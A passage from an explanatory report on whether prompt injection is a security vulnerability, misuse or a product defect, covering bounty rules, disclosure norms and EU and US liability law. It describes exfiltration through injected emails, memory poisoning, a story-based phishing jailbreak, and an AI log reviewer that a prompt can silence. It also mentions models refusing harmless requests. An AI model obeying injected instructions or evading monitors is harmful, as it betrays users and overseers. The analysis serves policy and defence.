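Severity scales are one reason for the separation. Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes for others, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders. If an injection makes it reveal another customer's order, the usual CVSS score works because the leak breaches confidentiality. If the chatbot produces something biased or dangerous, it harms people and the reputation or legal position of the company using it, and CVSS has no sensible way to measure that harm.

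Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems lists prompt injection as a vulnerability. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions in their name is "critical" if it needs no interaction from the victim and "important" if it needs some, such as a click. Content problems, from hate speech to election falsehoods, appear in a separate list without severity ratings. So Microsoft calls injection a vulnerability, as Miessler does, but like Thacker it judges each case by what the attacker can achieve.

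### The email leak under four sets of rules

Google's examples of bugs that qualify for its AI bounty programme include an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker's account, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. This nearly matches Thacker's second version. The top base reward for theft of sensitive data from one of Google's main products is $15,000, which multipliers can increase. SecurityWeek, however, reports that prompt injections are outside the programme. The two accounts are consistent if Google excludes only injections that change what the model tells the person typing them, which is probably what it means, since SecurityWeek describes the excluded issues as "content-related".

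Microsoft first considers whether the victim did anything. The user in the email case asks for a summary but clicks on nothing. EchoLeak, which also relied on Copilot retrieving an email, is known as a "zero-click" attack, so the leak in the email case would probably count as critical. The award also depends on the category. Microsoft lists a top award of $8,000 for a critical case of "inference manipulation", which includes prompt injection, and $12,000 for a critical case of "information disclosure". A report that qualifies for both receives the higher award, so a bug hunter who describes only the manipulation of the model could receive $4,000 less. These amounts are for the highest-quality reports under rules last revised in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) has since announced that it will assess reports as "complete" or "not complete", so the quality grades in the award table may be out of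 date.

This bounty is also limited to the consumer versions of Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant that EchoLeak affected, had its own bounty from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a live hacking event. Other reports may still qualify under Microsoft's standard award policy.

OpenAI would handle the leak as a safety issue. Its safety bounty, which began in March 2026, covers third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI says the programme is for serious risks that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its security bounty covers access to features or data beyond a user's permissions, and staff can move reports between the two programmes. The leak arguably fits either one, since the stranger gets data they had no permission to see, but the safety bounty explicitly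 covers this kind of leak.

That programme also requires the attack to work at least half the time. The requirement makes sense for staff who have to reproduce the attacks reported to them, because a model can respond differently to the same text. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a stranger who emails 1,000 people and succeeds with 30% of them gets data from 300 inboxes with an attack that falls below OpenAI's threshold.

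Anthropic's rules are the hardest to apply, because its security bounty doesn't mention prompt injection. The bounty excludes "model content and responses", which might rule out a report that Claude obeys instructions in emails. But it does cover faults in the application's code, such as loading images from any address. Someone who found the email leak in an Anthropic product would therefore do best to follow Thacker's advice and report the image loading.

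None of the four companies pays just for getting a model to follow an injected instruction. Microsoft is the most explicit about this. It excludes attempts to extract the system prompt and injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. Microsoft applied this policy when the engineer John Russell reported four flaws in Copilot, including direct and indirect injections that exposed its system prompt. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the findings didn't qualify as vulnerabilities.

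### What the label costs

When a programme wrongly closes an injection report as a duplicate, the hunter loses a payment, and the developer may miss the only warning about a second leak. Thacker suggests that hunters name the fault in the title and leave out the injection, as in "Data Exfiltration via Dynamic Image Rendering" or "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". The developer can also see from such a title where to start work.

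Closing several reports together is reasonable when one repair would fix them all. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause, and it warns that reports of ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, will probably be closed as duplicates while it works on a broader repair. The single-cause rule gives a strange result for the three email bugs, though. The hunter has found one bug if the underlying cause is the injection, but three if it is what the application permits. The best test is whether a single repair that the company is actually going to make would stop all of them.

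Vague report titles become riskier as the number of reports grows. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) cites figures from HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty among many others. They show a 540% rise in findings of prompt injection in 2025 and a 210% rise in confirmed reports of AI vulnerabilities of all kinds. Hunters now use AI to find bugs and write them up, and Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as it did in 2023. According to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (2026), HackerOne has responded by having AI agents automatically close clear cases of spam and duplication. There is no public evidence that these agents confuse different injection bugs, but people already do, and a title that says only "prompt injection" gives software little help in telling them apart.

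A label can also lead a bug hunter to report a flaw to the wrong company. Microsoft tells hunters to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A hunter who decides that a flaw in the model caused a Copilot leak would have to report it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's safety bounty is for OpenAI's own products. Each company could reasonably refer the hunter to the other.

The security firm Tenable found that a file's name could carry an injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, but had trouble reporting it. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records that the firm first contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025. GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable couldn't use. Four weeks later, Tenable noticed that the project's newly public files directed reports to Microsoft, GitHub's owner, and submitted the finding there. Most of the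 delay was unrelated to classification, but the outcome depended on it. The vendor concluded that an existing feature for marking folders as trusted should prevent the attack, and that the finding was therefore not a security issue.

### Whether to keep working injections secret

Someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix before publishing. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog mbgsec, argues that this custom makes no sense for individual injections because nobody can fix prompt injection. According to the post, a vendor that blocks one prompt will face another, often on the same day, and announcing a "fix" gives customers a false sense of safety. The post proposes treating injections like malware, which researchers share publicly as soon as they can without first reporting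 each new sample to Microsoft or Apple. Researchers would still privately report mistakes in an agent's architecture, which the vendor can correct.

This applies Thacker's distinction to publication, and it works well at the extremes. A leak through images needs months of secrecy, because the vendor can close it and criminals could use it in the meantime, but a new wording that gets a chatbot to talk like a pirate does not. EchoLeak shows the benefit of waiting. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a repair in April 2025 and found further problems in May, and that Aim Security withheld its research until the flaw was completely fixed.

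The comparison with malware is weak because injections are harder to share safely. As mbgsec notes, malware researchers mostly share a file's hash, a short fingerprint that lets others recognise the file without receiving a working copy. A hash is of little use against an injection, since changing one word changes the hash and the attack may work just as well. Researchers who want others to learn from an injection have to publish something close to the injection itself, which anyone can then try on every product that still has an open route for data to leave.

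Secrecy also has drawbacks, especially when repairs are slow. The security firm Varonis told Microsoft in December 2025 about CoSnitch, its name for a chain of flaws in Copilot. One flaw allowed a web page to plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the instructions remained even after the user changed their password or re-enrolled the device. Until Microsoft dealt with the problem, users unaware of it had no reason to check the assistant's memory.

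The companies' rules on publication differ widely. Anthropic supports public disclosure of security flaws but asks hunters to wait for its written confirmation. Participants in its separate jailbreak programme sign an agreement not to reveal jailbreaks, even resolved ones, without permission. Google will start publishing reports automatically if they are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, but no sooner than 30 days after the repair. A report of an email leak that earned $15,000 would qualify if Google applies the policy to its AI programme. Because publication follows a repair, the policy gives no guidance on injections that Google cannot repair.

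The log reviewer is such a case. Publishing a prompt that silences it would tell intruders what to write, and the vendor could not fully fix the flaw. If the finder and the vendor both kept quiet, customers would go on trusting a reviewer that an intruder can silence. A reasonable compromise would be to tell customers that the reviewer can be silenced and how often this worked in tests, but withhold the exact wording of the prompt. Customers could then decide whether to keep their older alarms.

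## The view that it is misuse of an AI system

Anthropic and OpenAI exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their security bounties but forbid them in the rules their customers agree to. People who see prompt injection as misuse think those rules are the right place to address it. They compare a user who talks a model past its restrictions to a customer who forges concert tickets on a copy shop's machine. The customer has violated the shop's rules and may go on to defraud people, but hasn't broken into the shop.

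### Talking a model past its rules

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research in which a user obtains a phishing email without asking for one. The user first tells the model about a novel whose main character, Bob, is a very convincing employee of a ticket company. Over the next two prompts, the user adds that Bob works in marketing and is writing to Alice about exclusive concert tickets, for which she must email her credit card details.

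At this point, the user has typed into their own account and received some text, and nobody else's data has moved. NIST's "misuse enablement" category covers this kind of case. The harm begins when someone sends the email and a real Alice replies with her card number. Other forbidden content can cause harm sooner. A fake sexual image of a real person, for example, harms that person as soon as it circulates. In both cases, the harm comes from the content or from what people later do with it.

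The remedies also differ from those for an ordinary security bug. Rescorla writes that model providers train the model to refuse and run separate filters over prompts and answers. Both methods are imperfect because people can phrase a request in endless ways and models respond unpredictably. Researchers recently got past the restrictions of various models by writing the forbidden request in verse.

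Companies can also act against the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits "jailbreaking or prompt injection" without prior authorisation. The ban is in a section on abuse of Anthropic's platform, which also bans paying with stolen cards and opening a new account after losing an earlier one. A separate section covers breaking into computer systems. Penalties range from a warning to loss of access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards", and users who break them can also lose access.

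Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Claude isn't available, so they don't show how many people lost an account over a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its most serious cases, which were operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. As well as banning accounts, the company shared intelligence about these operations with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

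Bans work only on people who need an account. As Rescorla points out, anyone can download an open model, leave out the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. Uncensored versions of popular open models are widely available. Someone with one of these can ask for a phishing email directly, so misuse doesn't require prompt injection. Rescorla concludes that nobody can realistically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and that policymakers should concentrate on its downstream effects. This fits the idea that the harm comes later, but it also means that the misuse view's remedies are weakest against the most capable offenders.

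### How CSET separates misuse from attacks

The best evidence on how misuse differs from other sources of harm comes from Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann started with more than 200 cases that CSET had already annotated from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses. For each case, the study traced the events between the deployment of the AI system and the harm. Six recurring mechanisms emerged, three of them intentional and three unintentional:

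- Harm by design: the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people.
- AI misuse: someone uses a system to do harm against its developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems: a cyberattack makes a system behave harmfully or fail to act.
- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results.
- Failures of human oversight: the people supervising a system don't catch or correct its mistakes.
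- Integration harm: a system works as intended but does harm in the setting where someone has put it. Hoffmann's examples include software that gave Starbucks employees unpredictable shifts.

The original cases were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann therefore sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the six mechanisms still applied. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, far more than any other mechanism. For 48 incidents, there was too little information about the AI system to tell misuse from harm by design. An incident could involve several mechanisms, so the counts don't add up to 200. Most of the incidents came from unintentional mechanisms.

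MIT's *Incident overview* reports a larger share of intentional harm, with a language model tagging about half of all incidents as intentionally caused. Two things may partly explain the difference. Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional in borderline cases unless there was evidence of intent, and the most common type of system in MIT's data generates deepfake videos, which people mostly use on purpose. Neither result shows how common misuse is in the world, because the AI Incident Database depends on journalism. Hoffmann suspects that it overrepresents misuse compared with less spectacular harms.

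Hoffmann distinguishes the three intentional mechanisms by who intends the harm. In harm by design, both the developer and the user intend it. In misuse, only the user or operator intends it. In an attack, the attacker intends it, but the developer and the company deploying the system do not. Hoffmann makes this distinction because the appropriate intervention depends on who intends the harm. By this rule, the email leak is an attack, because the stranger intended the harm and the user only wanted a summary.

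The rule is less helpful for jailbreaks, where the attacker and the user are the same person. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write malware is a user with harmful intentions, which sounds like misuse. But Hoffmann classifies jailbreaking as an attack and describes it as relying on prompt injection. The study acknowledges that the categories overlap, since people often attack AI systems in order to misuse them. It cites the same database entry, about an underground market in language models for malware and phishing, as evidence for both mechanisms.

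This double classification makes sense if the two labels describe different steps. Getting past the model's restrictions is an attack on those restrictions, and using the resulting malware against someone is misuse of the model. The misuse view is right about the second step and isn't obviously incompatible with calling the first an attack.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. Typing the story about Bob into a model that has no developer's prompt is therefore a jailbreak, not an injection. But many commercial chatbots have a system prompt, and there the same story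 could override both the developer's instructions and the model's training.

Classifying jailbreaks as misuse would remove much of the actual harm from the attack category. Hoffmann found that most attacks in the database were experiments that did no real-world harm. For example, researchers found flaws in GitHub Copilot that would have let an attacker leak a developer's data, and others showed they could make a Tesla on autopilot veer towards oncoming traffic. The attacks that did cause harm were often jailbreaks, beginning with users who got ChatGPT to produce violent and discriminatory text soon after its release. However, the study dates from October 2025, and companies have since given AI agents far more access to data and money.

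### The same words from three people

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, also classify by intent, but they distinguish only between accidental and deliberate harm. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble. She adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text, which lets Bob detect the error. A checksum doesn't stop an adversary, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new one. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise is a safety problem and Eve's tampering is a security problem, and they need different tools.

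In AI, safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attacks. Lin and colleagues treat both prompt injection and jailbreaking as security problems. They apply the word "misuse" to safety problems, such as a user relying on false medical advice that a model gave because of gaps in its training data, and to security problems, such as an attacker forcing a model to write malicious code. Their classification therefore gives little support for calling jailbreaks misuse instead of attacks.

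Suppose three people type the story about Bob into the same chatbot and get the same phishing email. The first only wants to see if the trick works, and she closes the window without using the email. The second is a researcher measuring how often the trick succeeds. The third is a thief, who sends the email to 1,000 people.

The thief fits the security category, because Lin and colleagues define it by malicious actors who exploit a weakness for a harmful purpose. The curious user is harder to place, because she got past the restrictions deliberately rather than by accident, but without malice or a harmful purpose. She belongs with the thief if "intentional" refers to getting past the restrictions, but fits neither category if it refers to the harm. The researcher doesn't intend harm either, yet Lin and colleagues list red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, among the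 methods of security research.

The model has the same flaw in all three cases, and training that stops one of these people will stop the others. Intent is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs fixing, though it matters a great deal to how the company should treat the person. The company might ignore the curious user, thank the researcher and report the thief to the police.

Companies often can't tell what a user intends, even after an investigation. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes about 35 research efforts that Anthropic found potentially concerning over 30 days. In the five cases Anthropic published, the users were working scientists who had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic could not be certain whether they meant harm. According to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons,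 surveillance*, Anthropic banned the accounts and, in the biological cases, also used outright refusals, weaker models and closer monitoring. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody.

Some people use a jailbreaking technique without knowing they are doing anything wrong. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Rescorla notes that this encourages users to try again with a plea such as "I will get fired if you don't help". An office manager who needs a sample phishing email for staff training might well do this. She may not know the provider has a rule against such emails, or she may reasonably assume the rule wasn't meant for her.

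The companies' policies avoid some of these difficulties by making the user's permission the test. Anthropic prohibits intentionally bypassing its restrictions without authorisation. OpenAI prohibits circumvention and "unsolicited safety testing", whatever the motive. The curious user has broken both companies' rules, and so has the researcher, unless the company agreed to the test, for example through a bounty programme. The thief has also broken the rules against fraud. Whether any of them has also broken hacking law is a separate question.

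Permission is much easier to check than motive, because a company knows whom it has authorised. But the rule also covers many harmless people, and its fairness depends on how the company enforces it. Anthropic makes one useful allowance by not counting a block by itself as a violation.

### When the user is the victim

The misuse view fails for indirect injection because the user in the email case did nothing wrong. Rescorla therefore classes jailbreaks as risks from users, and injected outside material as a risk from external systems and data.

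This view's remedies also fail. The stranger needs an email address but no account with the company that makes the model, so there may be no account to ban. Anthropic's policy applies to anyone who "submits inputs" to its products. If the assistant ran on Claude, the stranger's text would reach the model through the assistant, as part of the victim's request. A monitoring system that banned any account whose requests contained injected instructions could therefore ban the victim. The policy wouldn't justify that, since it prohibits only intentional bypassing, but then the company has nobody to penalise. Training the model to resist injections would still help, though that means improving the product rather than controlling its users.

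The same problem can arise when users enter the text themselves, as in Greshake and colleagues' case of a pasted passage that contains a hidden instruction. A company that classified incidents by the account that submitted the text would wrongly call this misuse.

Anthropic uses "prompt injection" in both senses in its policy. It prohibits users from doing it, and it tells customers who connect Claude to physical equipment to consider it as a risk to their own systems. It also makes people who build or deploy agents responsible for ensuring that the agents' actions comply with the rules. Under that provision, Anthropic is more likely to take action against the developer of the email assistant than against the stranger.

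Defenders of the misuse view could reply that "user" should include anyone who deliberately influences a system. One of Hoffmann's examples gives this reply some support. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then showed the pictures to people who searched for that phrase. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse, although the groups only published material for the search engine to read, and other people did the searching. If that is misuse, the stranger's email could be too.

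But this broader definition would defeat the purpose of the category. Hoffmann distinguishes misuse from other mechanisms so that people can choose the right intervention, and a usage policy does little to restrain someone who only publishes a web page or sends an email.

Defining misuse by the kind of harm doesn't help either. Rescorla mentions 18 academic papers, found in 2025, that contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to give a positive review. These injections stole no data, and any harm would lie in the content of the review. But the people who wrote the papers weren't using the AI system. A reviewer who pasted in a paper and trusted the result would be a victim, along with the journal.

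Some direct injections also cause problems for this view. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* lists a case in which a user on the social network X reportedly wrote a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Banning that user would not recover the tokens or stop another user from trying the same trick. The operator needs to limit what the bot can transfer and for whom. Intigriti's customer-service chatbot, which one customer could get to reveal another's order, needs similar limits.

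The misuse view can apply to jailbreaks in which the user wants forbidden content and the model returns it to that user alone. It can also apply to any harm the user goes on to do with that content, as long as its supporters accept that the jailbreak may also be an attack on the model's safeguards. It does not apply to indirect injection, or to direct injection that reaches other people's data, money or machines, which means it does not cover the email leak.

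## The view that it is a defect in the product

The stranger in the email case has no account to ban, and the victim may never learn who the stranger was. The company that sold the assistant is much easier to find. On the product-defect view, that company should pay for the leak because its product did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. People who hold this view can agree that the stranger committed an attack, but they add that it worked because the company sold an email assistant that follows instructions from strangers.

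### The case against the maker

The developer knew about the danger before selling the assistant. Researchers have written about prompt injection since 2022, and OpenAI has said that it is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", as Khanna points out in *Ignore Prior Instructions*. The developer still gave the model access to a private inbox, let it read mail from strangers, and allowed it to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an attacker can use injection to steal data from any agent that has all three. The developer could have prevented the theft by removing any one of them.

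The developer was also the only party who could have done this easily. A user can't tell from the screen that the assistant will load an image from any address on the internet, and the model's maker doesn't control what the application does with the model's output. An article in Lawfare argues more generally that the producer of an AI agent is usually best placed to reduce its risks, since the producer decides how to design and train it. A developer can also spread the cost of an occasional leak over all its customers, while a victim would bear it alone.

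Opponents reply that the maker shouldn't have to pay for a criminal's act. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, compares holding AI companies liable to making a carmaker pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison fits a thief who jailbreaks a chatbot to write phishing emails, because the thief, like the robber, is using the product. In the email case, the victim is the user, so a closer comparison would be a car that unlocks for anyone who asks. Whoever drives it away is guilty of theft, but the owner also has good reason to complain to the manufacturer.

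The other reply, which is harder to answer, is that perhaps nobody is entitled to expect a model that reads strangers' mail and never follows instructions in it, if nobody knows how to build one. This is a good defence for the model's maker, especially one that has trained its model to resist injection. It is a weaker defence for the developer of the email assistant, who could have blocked outside images without solving prompt injection. No similar fix exists for Thacker's log reviewer, which an intruder can silence with a line of text. Calling that product defective comes close to saying that nobody should sell it for unsupervised use.

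### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

The old rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats it as one, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the directive doesn't cover the contents of an e-book. It also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a free, open-source model into an email assistant and sells the result is still liable for defects in the model.

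Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The directive's introductory recitals add that a cybersecurity vulnerability can by itself make a product defective. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice that "the assistant may follow instructions in emails" would not be enough. But a court can't find a product defective just because a better one exists, so a newer model that resists injection more reliably would not prove that its predecessor was defective.

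Article 7 also mentions products whose purpose is to prevent damage, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. Courts must take into account any failure of such a product to do its job. The log reviewer fits the description of such a product well, although the companies that buy log reviewers cannot claim under the directive.

Article 13 deals with the getaway-car argument. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The claimant still has to establish the defect, and a successful attack is not enough to do so. A court may reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update. A developer might claim that a user was at fault for switching off the approval step for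 outgoing mail.

One of the manufacturer's several defences applies if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict or exclude this defence under certain conditions. It is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which has been public knowledge for four years, because the defence does not cover a known defect merely because nobody can cure it. The lack of a cure may still matter earlier in the case, when the court decides how much safety people are entitled to expect.

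Another defence protects the manufacturer of a component if the defect is due to the design of the product that contains it. In the email case, the model is arguably a component of the assistant. Its maker could say that the assistant was defective only because the developer let it load images from anywhere, which is Thacker's view of the root cause. The developer could reply, in line with Miessler's view, that the model was flawed from the start because it follows instructions from strangers. If both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either without waiting for them to settle this dispute.

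Someone who saw only a broken image at the bottom of a summary could find it difficult to prove that an AI product was defective. A claimant with a plausible case can therefore ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, which in the email case could include records of what the assistant read and displayed. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Under the recitals, claimants need not explain how the AI system works. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

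The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to products from before that date. The literal wording leaves a product launched on the day itself under neither set of rules, though Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) assumes that the new rules cover it. An email assistant on sale since 2025 stays under the old rules unless its developer substantially modifies it. An update that lets the assistant send mail, when it could previously only summarise it, might count as a substantial modification if it creates a hazard that the developer did not foresee in the original risk assessment.

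Member states have to write the directive into national law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, and ten other countries had published drafts. Ireland said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson found no published draft there on 4 December. The United Kingdom's Law Commission proposed a similar change in October, which would treat software and AI systems as products. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the final report is expected in late 2027.

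### What the victim of the email leak could claim

Suppose the user in the email case is a consumer in an EU country, the assistant went on sale in January 2027, and a court considers it defective. Under the directive, she would probably get no compensation for the stranger having copies of her private emails.

Compensation under the directive is limited to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The stranger copied her emails without destroying or corrupting them. According to the recitals, a data leak is distinct from destruction, and neither an invasion of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough for liability. If the stranger used a leaked login code to empty her bank account, the developer could argue strongly that this was a purely financial loss.

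She would have a stronger claim if the stranger's email had made the assistant delete her messages, or if the stranger had used the code to get into another account and erase her family photographs. Lost data count as damage if she doesn't use them for work and can't restore them for free. She could also claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, though she would have to link the illness to the defect. The directive therefore fits the file-deletion commands that Google found on public web pages better than it fits EchoLeak.

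The consumer may still have a claim for the leak itself under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which the directive does not affect. That claim would depend on whether a company had broken data-protection rules, not on whether the assistant was defective.

Suppose the user works for a small design firm and the leaked emails contain its clients' plans. The firm can't claim, because the directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings. Leaks and the loss of business data are also not types of damage it covers. A freelance designer is a natural person, but she couldn't claim for the leak either. If a defective product destroyed a laptop she used for both work and private life, she could claim for the laptop but not for files she used partly for work, because the European Union excluded such files to avoid an excessive number of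 lawsuits.

Most of the serious injections that researchers have demonstrated against workplace assistants involve this sort of business data. Much of the product-defect view is thus part of European law, including the principle that a criminal's involvement doesn't excuse the maker, but the law provides no compensation for the most obvious loss from injection. To recover that loss, a firm has to rely on its contract with the developer or on other national law, such as negligence.

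### Negligence and design defect in the United States

American claimants can argue that the developer was negligent, that the product was defective, or both. Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the manufacturer built it exactly as planned. The law firm McCarter & English says that some courts treat design defects as a kind of negligence, while others consider what a consumer would reasonably expect of the product.

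The developer appears to have a weak defense for the email leak under either approach. A reasonable developer would have foreseen the stranger's email and restricted the images, and few consumers expect that someone can control their assistant by sending them a message. A claim against the model's maker would be easier under the consumer expectations approach than under negligence, because the maker could answer a negligence claim by showing how much work it had put into training the model to resist such attacks.

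US law is less settled than European law on whether software is a product. The leading AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerns a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a character. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, but according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the federal court in Florida rejected this argument and let the family's lawsuit continue. A more detailed account by the lawyers Berbari and Laws says the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about what the characters said.

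The case did not involve prompt injection, and the ruling only allowed the claims to go forward. If other courts draw the same line between design and content, though, it will divide injection cases awkwardly. Loading images from any address is clearly a matter of design, but a summary that omits the bank's fraud warning at a stranger's request looks more like content. The victim's lawyer would presumably argue that the defect lay in letting a stranger influence the summary, not in the summary's wording. That seems the better argument, but a court could disagree.

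### The Guess settlement

American regulators have dealt with a similar problem before. In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against the clothing company Guess over SQL injection. *In the Matter of Guess?, Inc* (2003) alleges that the company's online shop had been open to such attacks since at least October 2000. In February 2002, a visitor used one to read customers' credit card numbers.

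The FTC stressed that the problem was well known. Security experts had been warning about such attacks since at least 1997, a security organisation had published free countermeasures in 1998, and reports of successful attacks had begun in 2000. Guess had not tested its site for such flaws or taken reasonable steps to keep visitors out of the tables that held other customers' details. Guess settled, and according to the FTC's announcement, the settlement required a comprehensive security programme for its websites.

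Khanna, writing in the *Cornell Policy Review*, sees the settlement as a model for handling prompt injection. The FTC expected a company to defend its customers against a well-known attack, and indirect injection is now well known too. Khanna proposes that the law require anyone who deploys an agent to take reasonable precautions against indirect injection, and make them liable for negligence if they don't. Agents that can write data or run code would need closer oversight, especially in high-risk industries.

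The settlement supports this proposal only in part. The FTC could point to "simple, publicly available measures" that would have stopped SQL injection, but no such measure stops prompt injection. Simple measures can prevent some of its consequences, so the comparison works for an assistant that loads images from anywhere but not for the log reviewer. The charges also rested on Guess's promise to customers that it kept their card details encrypted at all times, which the FTC alleged was false. A developer who advertises that "your inbox stays private" is in a similar position, but one who promises nothing about security is not. Because Guess settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right.

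The precedent fits Khanna's proposal closely in one respect. Guess ran the website but hadn't invented the database language that made the attack possible, so its counterpart today is the company that offers users an email assistant rather than the company that trained the model.

Negligence law requires reasonable care but has never required anyone to eliminate a risk. That limit matters more for prompt injection than it did for SQL injection. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is still an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. A developer who restricts images, requires approval for outgoing mail and tests the assistant regularly has probably done enough. If an attacker gets through anyway, the victim bears the loss. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer. Choosing between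 negligence and strict liability means deciding who should pay for the injections that careful companies fail to stop, and nobody yet knows how many there will be.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would write much of the product-defect view into federal law. It defines AI systems as products and would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Developers would also be strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they had taken all possible care.

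To prove a defective design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk. An assistant that loads images only from approved sites is such an alternative. No comparable design exists for the log reviewer, so its buyer would have to rely on an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable".

The bill counts financial and reputational injury as harm, so it could cover the emptied bank account that the European directive probably would not. It is less clear whether companies could sue. Some of the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but its list of those who may sue includes attorneys general and individuals and omits companies, so the design firm with the leaked plans might have to persuade an attorney general to act.

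Khanna's proposal would place the main burden on deployers, whereas the bill mostly spares a deployer who uses the product as its developer intended. Under the bill, such a deployer can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The bill's approach is better when a small business buys an assistant it has no way to inspect, while Khanna's is better when the buyer chose to connect the assistant to its most sensitive records.

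In autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, Hawley proposed another bill, this time with Senator Murphy. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him saying of agents at a Senate hearing, "At the end of the day, they're a product." MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. It would also make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack.

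This would matter for an injection that made a coding agent attack someone else's computers. It fits the email leak poorly, because an assistant that displays pictures has no hacking abilities in the ordinary sense. RedState thought the proposal was unlikely to advance before the next Congress.

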